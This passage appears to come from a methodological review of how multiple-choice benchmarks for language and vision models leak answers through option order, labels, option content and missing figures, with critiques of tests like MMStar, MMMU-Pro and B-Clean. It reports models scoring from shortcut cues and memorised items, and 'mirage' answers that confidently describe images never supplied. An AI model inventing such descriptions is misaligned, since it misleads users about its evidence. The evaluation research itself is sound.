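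The forced-placement argument assumes that the model's habit is the same in all four rounds, so these scores don't contradict it. Here the examples changed the habit each round so that it always favored the key. An auditor who uses solved examples should therefore keep them unchanged while moving the keys of the test items.

Nowak and colleagues then tried to remove the cues. Replacing the letters A to D with identical dashes lowered the scores somewhat. Asking for the full text of the answer instead of a letter lowered them more, probably because a run of identical letters is easier to continue than a run of unrelated phrases. With both changes, averages fell to between 27% and 54%, and seven of the 13 models came within about six points of chance. The main cue was thus the pattern of answers in the examples, which letter answers and distinct labels made easier to exploit. (Dashes seem to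 help people as well. Palmer and Sauer (2017), in *Reducing Position Effects in Guessing from Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that test-takers who were guessing avoided the outer slots less when the labels had no order.)

Nowak and colleagues report inconsistent results for one control. When they left the keys in their original random order, every model scored around 25% according to their text, but scores ranged from 34% to 99% in their detailed results. If the higher figures are right, aligned examples can't be the whole explanation.

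The same cue can inflate scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 64% with the options in their original order and up to 94% when the correct answers in the questions and the examples moved together. When the options were marked with dashes and the model answered with the full text of an option, it scored between 73% and 75% in every order.

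### Changing only the labels

Labels can shift scores even when there are no examples to copy and the order of the options is controlled. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models on five sets of questions about images. They combined four sets of labels (A, a, 1 or I), four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options to make 48 formats with the same meaning. They also rotated the options to cancel out any preference for certain positions.

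The rankings still changed. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest to first between two formats, with a difference of nearly 50 points in accuracy. Other results were steadier. On two datasets, the top model stayed the same throughout, and GPT-5.2-mini varied by only about 4 points on the one dataset where Rosenthal and colleagues tested it.

Part of the cause is how a model splits text into tokens, the units it processes. Some models merge an opening bracket and the letter A into one token, so the plain "A" token they are supposed to answer with never appears in the question. Gemma 3 kept the letters separate in every format, and its accuracy varied least.

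Labels matter less in some other settings. On the Ukrainian items, replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits changed three models' scores by less than 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the first slot equally with all three sets of labels, which suggests that its bias depends more on position than on the letter. In *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025), where several options can be correct, three models found the exact set of answers for an average of 35.5% of questions with digits as labels and 30.7% with lower-case letters.

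Unlike a skewed answer key, the format of the option labels, such as whether the letters are in brackets, contains no information about which option is correct, so it adds error to the scores but doesn't create a shortcut. An auditor who compares two conditions, such as items with and without their charts, still has to use the same format for both, because otherwise the difference in scores may come from the format.

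### Two kinds of sensitivity to order

Researchers often summarize a model's sensitivity to option order in one number, such as the standard deviation of the shares of its answers that go to A, B, C and D. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that this number is exactly the product of two quantities. In the paper, the model answers each question once in every rotation of its options, so each option appears once under each letter. If the model chooses the same option every time, its answers to that question are spread evenly across the letters, so only questions on which it changes its answer can make the overall shares unequal. The first quantity, the flip rate, is the share of such questions. The second, the positional skew, measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters, again as a standard deviation.

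Suppose one model changes its answer on 10% of four-option questions and always picks A on those. Its skew is 0.433, and the product is 0.043. Another model changes its answer on half of the questions, picking A for 40% of those answers and each of the other letters for 20%. Its skew is only 0.087, but the product is also 0.043. The two models get the same score even though the first has a strong bias toward A that affects few questions and the second has a weak bias but answers inconsistently half of the time.

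Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate (how often reordering the options changed a model's answer) fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips occurred mostly on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. The skew followed the model's general preference for certain letters.

One common remedy is to divide the probability of each letter by the model's average preference for it. Another is to ask each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and pick the option with the highest combined probability.

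| Remedy | Accuracy gap between best and worst key letter | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | n/a | n/a |
| Dividing out the letter preference | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Combining an order with its reverse | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |

Dividing out the preference reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. Combining two orders removed about a third of the flips, but often by making the model consistently choose a wrong answer. So a model whose answers don't depend on order may still be wrong.

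A stable answer may also be right for the wrong reason. A solver that always picks the longest option has a flip rate of zero and gets the catalyst item right in every order. Stability under reordering is therefore no evidence of multi-step reasoning, although a high flip rate is a good reason to doubt it.

### What shuffling leaves in place

It is worth spreading the correct answers evenly across the answer positions, which takes no extra effort. A model that chooses by position alone will then score exactly at chance. But shuffling can't stop a model from recognising an option by its content, and GPT-5.6 was right about half the time on the Ukrainian items wherever the correct answer was placed.

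Numerical options keep another cue after shuffling. Huntley and Welch (1993), in *Numerical Answer Options*, note the common advice to arrange them in ascending or descending order. If a writer follows this advice and tends to put the correct answer in the middle position, the correct answer will also be a middle value, and shuffling won't change that.

Some test-takers act on this by avoiding the extreme values. A study guide from the University of Wisconsin–Stevens Point advises students to eliminate the highest and lowest options when the numbers vary greatly. In *Meta-Solving Multiple Choice*, the mathematician Tanya Khovanova describes students who guessed at contest questions with options in increasing order. None of them chose the first or last option, and they did worse than chance, so the contest's designers had evidently not favoured middle values.

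There is little direct evidence on whether language models favour middle values. Studies of position bias generally record the slot a model chose, not the rank of the number in it. Slot and rank can differ when the options are unsorted, and when they are sorted, the usual analysis can't tell whether a model favours the slot or the value.

An auditor could adapt the forced-placement test to find out. One suitable question about the catalyst chart is "What is the yield of R at 80 °C?" The correct answer is 54%, and the chart also contains higher and lower values that can serve as wrong options.

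| Distractors | Rank of the key |
|---|---|
| 66%, 72%, 78% | Lowest |
| 42%, 72%, 78% | Second-lowest |
| 30%, 42%, 72% | Second-highest |
| 30%, 42%, 48% | Highest |

If a solver chooses by rank alone, its accuracies over the four versions add up to 1, for the same reason as with slots. This test is harder to interpret than the original because the distractors change too, and some may be more tempting than others. As with option length, a simpler first check is to count how often the key has each rank across the benchmark.

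Questions that ask for a sequence have the same problem. If a passage describes events chronologically, a solver can put them in order by copying the order of mention. Some spatial questions about video have similarly skewed orders of objects. In the ranking variant of the catalyst item, an auditor has to reorder the legend itself to catch a solver who copies it.

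## Hiding the question and showing only the options

Shuffling the options shows whether a model responds to their content, and the options-only test measures how well it can score from that content alone. An auditor removes the stem and any figure or passage, shows the model only the options, and asks it to choose. If the model scores well above chance, something in the options, or in its memory of them, points to the correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault in the items.

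### Running the test

The prompt should explain that the question is missing, because a model may otherwise treat the task as a mistake and decline to answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2026) told models to use "any strategy necessary". With a standard prompt from an evaluation library instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score on a set of school science questions fell from 48.4% to 41.3%. The researchers attribute such drops mainly to models abstaining. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option also usually lowered scores by a few points. An options-only score is therefore a minimum, which a better prompt might raise.

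The auditor also has to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model declines 60 of 300 four-option items and gets 84 of the other 240 right. Counting refusals as wrong gives 28%. That is close to the usual chance score of 25%, but well above the 20% that a model would average by declining 60 items and guessing on the rest. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave each unusable answer a quarter of a mark, which in this example gives 33% and keeps the chance baseline at 25%. Dropping the refusals gives 35%, which may be too generous if the model declined the items whose options gave it the fewest clues.

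Many studies compare the options-only score with a majority baseline, the score from always choosing the letter that is most often correct. The correction for position habits from the previous section applies here too. Zotos and colleagues question whether random guessing is a suitable baseline for language models, and the 2024 study recommends publishing the options-only score as a stronger baseline.

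A single run can't identify which items have options that give away the answer, because random guessing gets a quarter of four-option items right. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) show the model each item's options in four random orders and flag the item if the model picks the correct answer in at least two. That threshold is lenient, since a model that guessed at random each time would meet it on 26% of four-option items. Requiring at least three correct picks would lower that to 5%, and requiring all four would lower it to 0.4%.

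### Three explanations, tested on older models

Earlier researchers had to train a classifier on part of the input to find such cues. In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues showed that ready-made language models could exploit them after seeing 5 to 25 solved examples. They tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. The options-only score was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Llama 2 had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag is the only one of the three datasets in which people wrote the keys and a model wrote the distractors, so a difference in style may have revealed the keys.

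They then looked for the cause, and first tested whether the models had memorized the answers. They gave the models the question but replaced all four options with the correct answer, left them blank, or omitted them, so a model could name the right letter only by remembering it. The scores rose above the majority baseline only once, and barely. But these prompts detect only memory of a letter. A model that remembered which of the four phrases was correct, but not its letter, would fail them and still do well when shown only the options.

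Next, they tested whether an option looks right or wrong on its own. The model saw one option at a time and labelled it true or false. If it labelled n options true and the key was among them, it earned 1/n of a mark. It earned nothing if it rejected the key but accepted another option, and a quarter of a mark if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they had been comparing options. Some cues appear only in comparison. For example, option C of the catalyst item is noticeably long only beside A, B and D. On HellaSwag, however, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time, possibly because the dataset's long options were hard to process when listed together.

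The third explanation was that the models work out the missing question. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this method was about as accurate as the plain options-only prompt, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model's own question helped more than a random one from the same benchmark. But the self-written question and the options-only prompt often led to correct answers on different items, with an average kappa of only 0.32.

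The researchers also read a sample of the questions that Llama 2 wrote for ARC. Among those with an answer in the options, 43 led the model to the correct option, and 42% of these meant the same as the hidden question. Another 41 led it to a wrong option, and none of these meant the same as the hidden question. Balepur and colleagues concluded that models sometimes recover the question, and that artefacts could explain the rest of their success.

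In reading comprehension, the auditor has to remove the passage as well as the question. *No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) reports that closed models given only the options, with no solved examples, beat the majority baseline on all five benchmarks tested. When the researchers told the models to discard options one by one, or to invent a passage that would justify an option, accuracy stayed close to the score without those instructions. They take this as a sign of genuine reasoning. Similar scores are weak evidence of that, because two methods can earn the same score by getting different items right.

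### Models that reason before answering

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their scores on most tests and might also make them better at guessing. Balepur and colleagues tested this on 12 models in the 2026 study, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA, with and without the question, and with and without reasoning.

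Reasoning significantly raised accuracy on the full items in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, but raised options-only accuracy in only 15. All the models beat chance without the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Setting GPT-5 Mini to reason for longer greatly lengthened its written reasoning but raised its options-only score only slightly, perhaps because four options contain little to reason about.

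The researchers read 180 of these reasoning traces, all on ARC items, and found five strategies. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, identified patterns among the options, guessed the question, or used shallow cues, for example by choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In one trace, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, decided that teachers ask about renewable resources more often, and chose trees.

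When a trace included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Traces that used shallow cues had about half the odds of ending in a right answer on ARC, but the effect on MMLU was unclear. The better guesses seem to come from the more sophisticated strategies.

This depends on the traces accurately describing how the models chose. GPT-5 read the traces and correctly identified the chosen option more than 90% of the time. When the researchers tampered with 42 items, for example by duplicating the correct answer, the models always mentioned the change or switched their answer. These checks show that the traces match the answers and that models report obvious oddities, but a model could still be swayed by something subtler, such as option length, without mentioning it. Balepur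 and colleagues call the traces only "soft evidence".

Traces can nevertheless help an editor find a bad item. One question was which of four objects would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine without seeing the question, because the other three belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

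### Memory of the benchmark

Cao and colleagues attribute most of models' success at answering from the options alone to contamination. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, leaving out chat models because these may have learned to reject a prompt without a question. Qwen2 72B scored over 50% on four of the benchmarks when shown only the options.

Shuffling the options made almost no difference, with the average on ARC moving from 38.4% to 38.2%. Replacing the distractors with ones from other items in the same subject, while keeping the key, cut Qwen2 72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. Cao and colleagues infer that models remember particular sets of options. But a model that compares options would also do worse, because distractors written for a particular key tend to resemble it in ways that reveal it, as in the convergence flaw, and borrowed distractors lack that resemblance.

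They also deliberately contaminated Llama 2 7B by training it on test items from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Memorisation can therefore have a very large effect, and the smaller rise suggests that the model also learned something general about what correct answers look like. Whether memorisation explains the scores of the released models is unclear because their training data is not public. The 2024 study found no sign of memorisation, but it tested for remembered answer letters, so the two results are compatible.

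Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested more recent models on medical exam questions. The strongest models could reconstruct about one question in four from the options alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal use this as a rough measure of memory but concede that distinctive options might let a model infer the question. The models remained accurate on full items whose questions they could not reconstruct, so memorised questions probably contribute little to those scores.

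Freshly generated items largely avoid this ambiguity, because a model can't have memorised an unpublished item. It may still have read the article the figure came from.

### Whether options-only success is a fault

Critics of such items, including Cho, So and Lee (2026) in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, argue that if a model can pick the correct answer from the options alone, its accuracy on the full items does not measure comprehension. They reason that an item tests understanding of a question only if the solver needs the question, and such a model evidently does not.

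Balepur and colleagues (2026) accept that models succeed without the question, but they don't think this is always a flaw. They argue that multiple-choice tests are supposed to measure skills such as recalling facts and eliminating false options, and that reconstructing a missing question may be harder than answering it. This defence works well for the item about trees. A model that works out that the question is about renewable resources, and knows that trees are renewable, has the knowledge the item tests.

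Hiding the question works badly for the catalyst item. The options reveal most of the question, but not which catalyst it is about or what that catalyst's line does on the chart. To choose option C, a model would have to rely on the option's wording or on chemistry, and even if it used sound chemistry to rule out the other options, it would not be reading the chart.

How to interpret options-only success therefore depends on where the answer comes from. Inferring the question from the options can be a legitimate, though indirect, way to show general knowledge. But if the answer depends on a figure or passage, even a perfectly reconstructed question doesn't supply the evidence needed to answer it. Options-only success on a benchmark of multi-step reasoning over figures therefore shows that the items are flawed, however clever the guessing.

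A model that can guess the key without the chart may still read the chart when it has one, so the critics' conclusion about the model goes too far. On ARC and MMLU, the models in the 2026 study scored far higher with the question than without it, so they weren't relying on the options alone. When they mentioned shallow cues on full items, they had normally already solved the item and were using the cues as a check. Options-only success shows how many marks a model can get without the evidence, but not that it gets them that way on the full test.

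A score near chance does not show that an item is sound. The ranking variant of the catalyst item gives away its answer through the order of the legend, which the solver can't see in this test. Other items give away their answers only when the stem is visible, and a stronger model may find cues that a weaker one missed.

Some formats resist guessing from the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* reports an options-only test on 1,655 four-option items from Swiss law exams. The test used the two models that had gained most from the options of the Ukrainian judges' exam, and neither showed a comparable gain on the Swiss items. Every Swiss option refers to numbered statements in the stem, as in "ii and iii", whereas many of the Ukrainian options are legal propositions that a model can judge without seeing the question.

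### Showing the picture but not the question

An auditor can also hide the question but keep the picture and the options. *Mitigating Easy Option Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Zhang, Li and Fernando, 2025) tested five models this way on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos. The models averaged 61.1% on the full items and 51.6% without the question. The paper calls this problem Easy Options Bias.

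Their explanation is that the correct option usually describes something in the picture and the wrong ones often don't. To test this, they used CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image, and picked the option with the best match. This rule scored 42.1% on average without any reasoning about the question.

The researchers also wrote new distractors to fit the picture. On NExT-QA, a set of five-option questions about videos, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score without the question fell from 62.3% to 25.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Its score with the question fell from 79.6% to 50.4%. The researchers ran no human study of the new distractors' quality, so some of the second drop may come from distractors that are also correct.

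Zhang and colleagues report that over 80% of questions suffer from the bias, but this figure is misleading because it includes every question that at least one of the five models answered correctly without seeing it. If the models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 67% of five-option questions (1 − 0.8⁵) and 76% of four-option ones. The share of questions that all five models answered correctly is more informative. It was 27% for NExT-QA, compared with about 0.03% expected from independent guessing.

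The catalyst item has the same flaw. Options A and D both have catalyst S overtaking another catalyst, but S has the lowest yield across the whole chart. Option B has P overtaking a catalyst whose yield stays level, but the chart shows no overtaking by P and no level yield. Only option C matches a line on the chart, so a solver with the chart and the options can answer without knowing that the question is about R. The solver still has to read the chart to check the four statements, but doesn't have to work out which lines and values the question requires.

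A better item would have distractors that are true of something else in the chart. For example, the options for "What is the yield of R at 80 °C?" could be 72%, 54%, 42% and 30%, each the yield of a different catalyst at that temperature. Only the question makes 54% the right answer. Items that ask "Which of these statements about the chart is true?" can't meet this standard because their questions add almost nothing by design, so a high score on them with the question hidden is no cause for concern.

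### Measuring how much the question contributes

The simplest measure compares scores with and without the question. Cao and colleagues report that InternLM2.5 7B scored 89.2% on HellaSwag with the question and 74.9% from the options alone. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept 78% of its margin over guessing when the question was hidden. This ratio doesn't show which of the model's answers depended on the question.

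Cho and colleagues measure how much each of a model's answers depends on the options and how much on the question. They run each item with and without the question and take the two options that the model ranks highest when it sees the question. The gap between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to these two options without the question is the part due to the options. Whatever the question adds to that gap is the part due to the question. If the part due to the options is larger, they call the decision choice sensitive.

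When the models saw a list of options, between 20% and 40% of their decisions were choice sensitive. The share rose to between 50% and 60% when the researchers removed the list and instead compared how probable each option was as a continuation of the question. On MMLU with lettered options, Llama 3.1 8B answered 67.8% of the items correctly, and about a fifth of those correct answers were choice sensitive.

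Cho and colleagues also propose a score that removes the options' own appeal, the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ). For an option x, a question Q and a list of options C, it is

NPSQ = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)].

The numerator is the change in option x's log-probability when the question appears. The denominator is the largest possible increase, so the score is 1 if the question raises x's probability to 100%, 0 if it leaves the probability unchanged, and negative if it lowers it. The option with the highest NPSQ counts as the model's answer.

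One test of NPSQ replaced a distractor in each item with the irrelevant phrase "Hello, everyone." With options scored as continuations, Llama 3.1 8B chose this phrase on 93% of HellaSwag items, because it is short and common. Under NPSQ, it did so on fewer than 0.2%. NPSQ gave less protection with lettered options. On MMLU, the model chose a distractor that told it to ignore the other options in 27% of its answers under ordinary scoring and 10% under NPSQ.

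NPSQ has a drawback, which some invented probabilities for the catalyst item illustrate. Here Q includes the chart as well as the stem.

| Option | Probability without the question | Probability with the question | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| C (key) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The model is 85% confident in C, the right answer, but NPSQ records its answer as D because the question and chart raised D's probability by a larger share of the possible increase. This is a reasonable warning that the model's confidence in C came mostly from the options. It is a harsh way to score the model, though, since a model that already favoured the right answer has little room to improve. The method also requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict, and it suits models that answer immediately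 better than those that write out their reasoning first.

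## Hiding the figure

For an item about a chart, the options-only test hides more than necessary because it removes the stem as well as the figure. The no-figure test removes only the figure. The auditor compares the model's score on this test with the chance baseline and with its score on the complete items. Many papers call the no-figure test "blind", a name they also use for the options-only test.

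The stem can make the answer much easier to guess. Even if an editor cuts the mention of heat from option C of the catalyst item, the stem still gives a temperature range, and a model trained on some chemistry will predict that the yield falls.

### Ways to take the figure away

The simplest method is to delete the image and leave the prompt unchanged. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts that told the model to answer from the image provided and select exactly one option. A model that follows those instructions can't report the missing image, so the design makes refusals rare. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) also removed the images from 1,116 science questions without telling the models, and scored refusals as wrong. The 28 models it tested mentioned the missing image in only 9.2% of their responses.

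The auditor can instead tell the model that the image is missing. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026), a benchmark on how charts are put together, adds a sentence saying so. Models can still give invalid responses. On one type of question, MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave 114 and InternVL3-8B gave 73. If these count as wrong, the score understates how well the questions can be answered from the text alone.

Another method replaces the figure with a different image. Some models won't run without an image, and *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gave two of them plain grey pictures. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses blank, noisy and unrelated images, while *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) also includes incorrect images from the question's field. For the catalyst item, that could be a chart of four other catalysts. A model that reads this chart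 carefully may choose a wrong option as a result, so its score no longer measures only what can be answered from the text.

In both papers, the model is supposed to notice the problem, and a second model judges whether it did. But the basic prompt in *Detect Before You Leap* asks for the option letter with no explanation, so a model that follows the prompt cannot say that the image is useless.

Finally, the auditor can remove the figure but supply its caption or the surrounding text. This is a stricter test for machine-written items, since the generator often worked from that text. *CLEAR* (2026), which presents a tool for converting PDFs into text, used a version of this test to build questions that require facts from two figures. A model tried to answer each question from the paper's text, without the descriptions of the images. A question was kept only if the model failed, so a refusal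 would count in the question's favour. After a human check, 19 questions remained.

### Benchmarks built by removing guessable items

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* gave 22 text-only language models the questions from six image benchmarks. Google's GeminiPro scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college exam questions where guessing scores 22.1%. For 57.2% of the items in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, at least six of eight strong models answered correctly.

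The researchers then built a new benchmark, MMStar, from the same six sources. They kept an item only if no more than two of eight text-only models got it right, which cut the pool by 48%, from 22,401 items to 11,607. Three experts chose the final 1,500. Some of the discarded items were probably sound, since the filter would reject 32% of flawless four-option items if all eight models guessed independently.

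Text-only models scored between 7.2% and 26.4% on MMStar, where chance is 24.6%. The paper presents these scores as proof that the items need their images, but guessing can't explain the lowest ones. The paper suggests refusals as a possible cause, since the smallest model refused least and scored highest. Selection also affects the scores of the eight models used to filter the items. GPT-4 Turbo's 12.2% is low partly because the filter removed many items the model had answered correctly.

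The paper also proposes two measures. Multi-modal gain is a model's score with images minus its score without them. Multi-modal leakage is the model's score without images minus the score of the text-only language model it was built on, or zero if the difference is negative. Leakage is meant to show that a model memorised test items during its training on images. For example, Sphinx-X-MoE averaged 43.7% without images on the six benchmarks and its language model, Mixtral, averaged 29.5%, a leakage of 14.2 points.

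Most of that gap may have nothing to do with memorisation. When Mixtral was given two solved examples first, included to reduce refusals and badly formatted answers, its average rose to 38.7%. Against that score, the leakage is only 5 points. The same comparison cuts Monkey-Chat's leakage from 14.2 points to about 4.

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a more careful filter to build *MMMU-Pro* from MMMU. They had four text-only models answer each question ten times, and the models had to choose an option even if they said they needed the image. The researchers removed a question if at least three models were each right more than five times. A model guessing afresh each time would be right more than five times on about 2% of four-option questions, so guessing would almost never lead to a question's removal. Even if each model repeated its first guess every time, at least three of the four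 would be right on only 5% of these questions.

One of the questions asks for the labels of five stages of a viral infection, marked A to E in a figure. The correct option lists the stages in their natural order, from attachment to the bursting of the cell. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, wrote that it could not see the image and chose that option anyway.

Yue and colleagues sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, and experts dropped 70 of them while raising the number of options from four to as many as ten. This lowered the score expected from random guessing from 24.9% to 12.8%. Another version puts the whole question inside a screenshot or photo.

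Text-only filters have since become common. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one as part of the five checks that each item must pass, and its questions ask for short answers instead of offering options. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) screened most of 43 benchmarks this way, dropping items on which a group of models' average score was at least two thirds without the image. This filter and a second one, which drops items that every model gets right, together removed 30% of 386,324 items.

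### MIRAGE

Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a response that describes an image the model never received, without expressing doubt. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about missing images, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro answered that there were ninety-eight people. A written explanation that refers to a figure is therefore poor evidence that the model used one.

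In their main experiment, Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). When the images were removed and the models weren't told, they kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. Asadi and colleagues attribute the higher medical averages to the difficulty of writing expert medical questions and to how much medicine depends on statistics, which models absorb in training.

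The ratio of the two scores is easy to misread because it normally can't fall to zero. A model that learns nothing from the text still guesses, so its expected ratio is the chance baseline divided by its accuracy with the images. The VQA-RAD questions tested here are all yes-or-no, so a model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them has an expected ratio of 71%. If it scored 100% with the images, the expected ratio would still be 50%.

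The share of the margin over chance, used earlier for options-only scores, avoids this problem. Asadi and colleagues report enough detail to calculate it for three models on three benchmarks. Chance depends on the number of options. They used the four-option form of MMMU-Pro, not the harder ten-option one. They describe MicroVQA as a five-option test, but Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, give its chance baseline as 22.0%, so some items must have fewer options.

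| Benchmark and chance baseline | Model | Without images | With images | Ratio | Share of margin over chance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, 24.9% | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
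| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, 22.0% | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |

The nine ratios average 63%, and the share of the margin over chance averages 46%. Even 46% is a lot, given that MMMU-Pro had filtered out the questions that text-only models of 2024 could answer. About a year later, these models answered nearly half of the remaining questions correctly without the figure. The newer models may be better at guessing, or the questions may have entered their training data.

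Asadi and colleagues say that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The table also contradicts this claim for Gemini 3 Pro on two of the three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The counts may come from a different run, but the claim is too strong as it stands.

### Silent removal against an instruction to guess

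Asadi and colleagues then compared removing the image silently with telling GPT-5.1 it was gone and asking for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks tested when told the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, its score was higher with silent removal in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. They conclude that the model works differently when it assumes an image is there, using hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when openly guessing.

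This is possible, but the comparison covers only one model, and the two prompts differ in other ways. The guessing prompt also told the model to rely on its knowledge and to give a reason for its choice, and either request could change the answers. Whatever the explanation, a benchmark builder who tests items only with an instruction to guess may miss some that leak, so it is worth running both versions and reporting the higher score.

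Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's score without images on both benchmarks where this was tested. The name gives no information about the figure, so the model had presumably learned something about these benchmarks during training, whether particular items or the general style of their answers.

### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the frontier models they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 percentage points. Qwen had released the model about nine months before ReXVQA came out, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test.

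The way ReXVQA was built helps explain this. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' written reports alone (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so it couldn't check whether a question required the X-ray. More than a third of the questions are about findings that are absent, and a model trained on 100,000 examples can probably learn which findings GPT-4o tends to present as absent. Radiologists reviewed samples of the questions to check whether they were correct, demanded expertise and matched the image, but a question can meet all three criteria and still give away its answer.

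The human comparison is weaker than it sounds. The "radiologists" were three residents, doctors still in specialist training, who answered questions on 200 sampled cases. The best scored 77.3%. The text-only model also had the advantage of training on a huge number of questions from the same generator. Its score shows that regularities in ReXVQA's wording are enough to pass the test, but not that the frontier models or the residents used them.

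### B-Clean and the cost of filtering by luck

As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean. Each model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then remove every item that any model got right and compare the models on the remaining items with images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 75.3% of MMMU-Pro, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% of MicroVQA.

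Most of those removals could happen on a benchmark with no flaws. Three independent guessers all miss a four-option item with probability 0.75³, or 42%, so the rule would discard the other 58%. With five options, it would discard 49%. The paper calls the removed items "compromised", but its rule can't distinguish leaked answers from lucky guesses.

The filter also distorts the scores on the items it keeps. Suppose a flawless benchmark has five options per item, and a model can read half of the figures. On the other half, it repeats the guess it made without the image. Its score on the full benchmark is 60%, with 50 points from reading and 10 from lucky guesses. The filter removes every item the model guessed correctly without the image, so all the remaining guesses are wrong. The score falls to 50%, even though none of the items was flawed.

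This helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA with the images provided, when random guessing would score about 20%. The model probably often repeated the answer it had given without the images, and the filter had kept only questions where that answer was wrong. The score therefore doesn't show that the model sees worse than chance.

Items with mistaken keys are another problem, because they tend to survive filtering. A competent model is unlikely to choose the keyed answer when it is wrong. If these items make up 5% of a benchmark and all of them pass a filter that keeps 23% of all items, they make up about 22% of the filtered benchmark.

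Asadi and colleagues warn that scores on a cleaned benchmark are only relative, and that models not used in the cleaning can't fairly be compared on it. They still cite changed rankings on two of the three benchmarks as a sign that the original rankings were inflated. In both cases, the only change was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. After cleaning, they were 1.1 points apart on 428 items and 2.0 points apart on 514, and both gaps are within sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro came first throughout.

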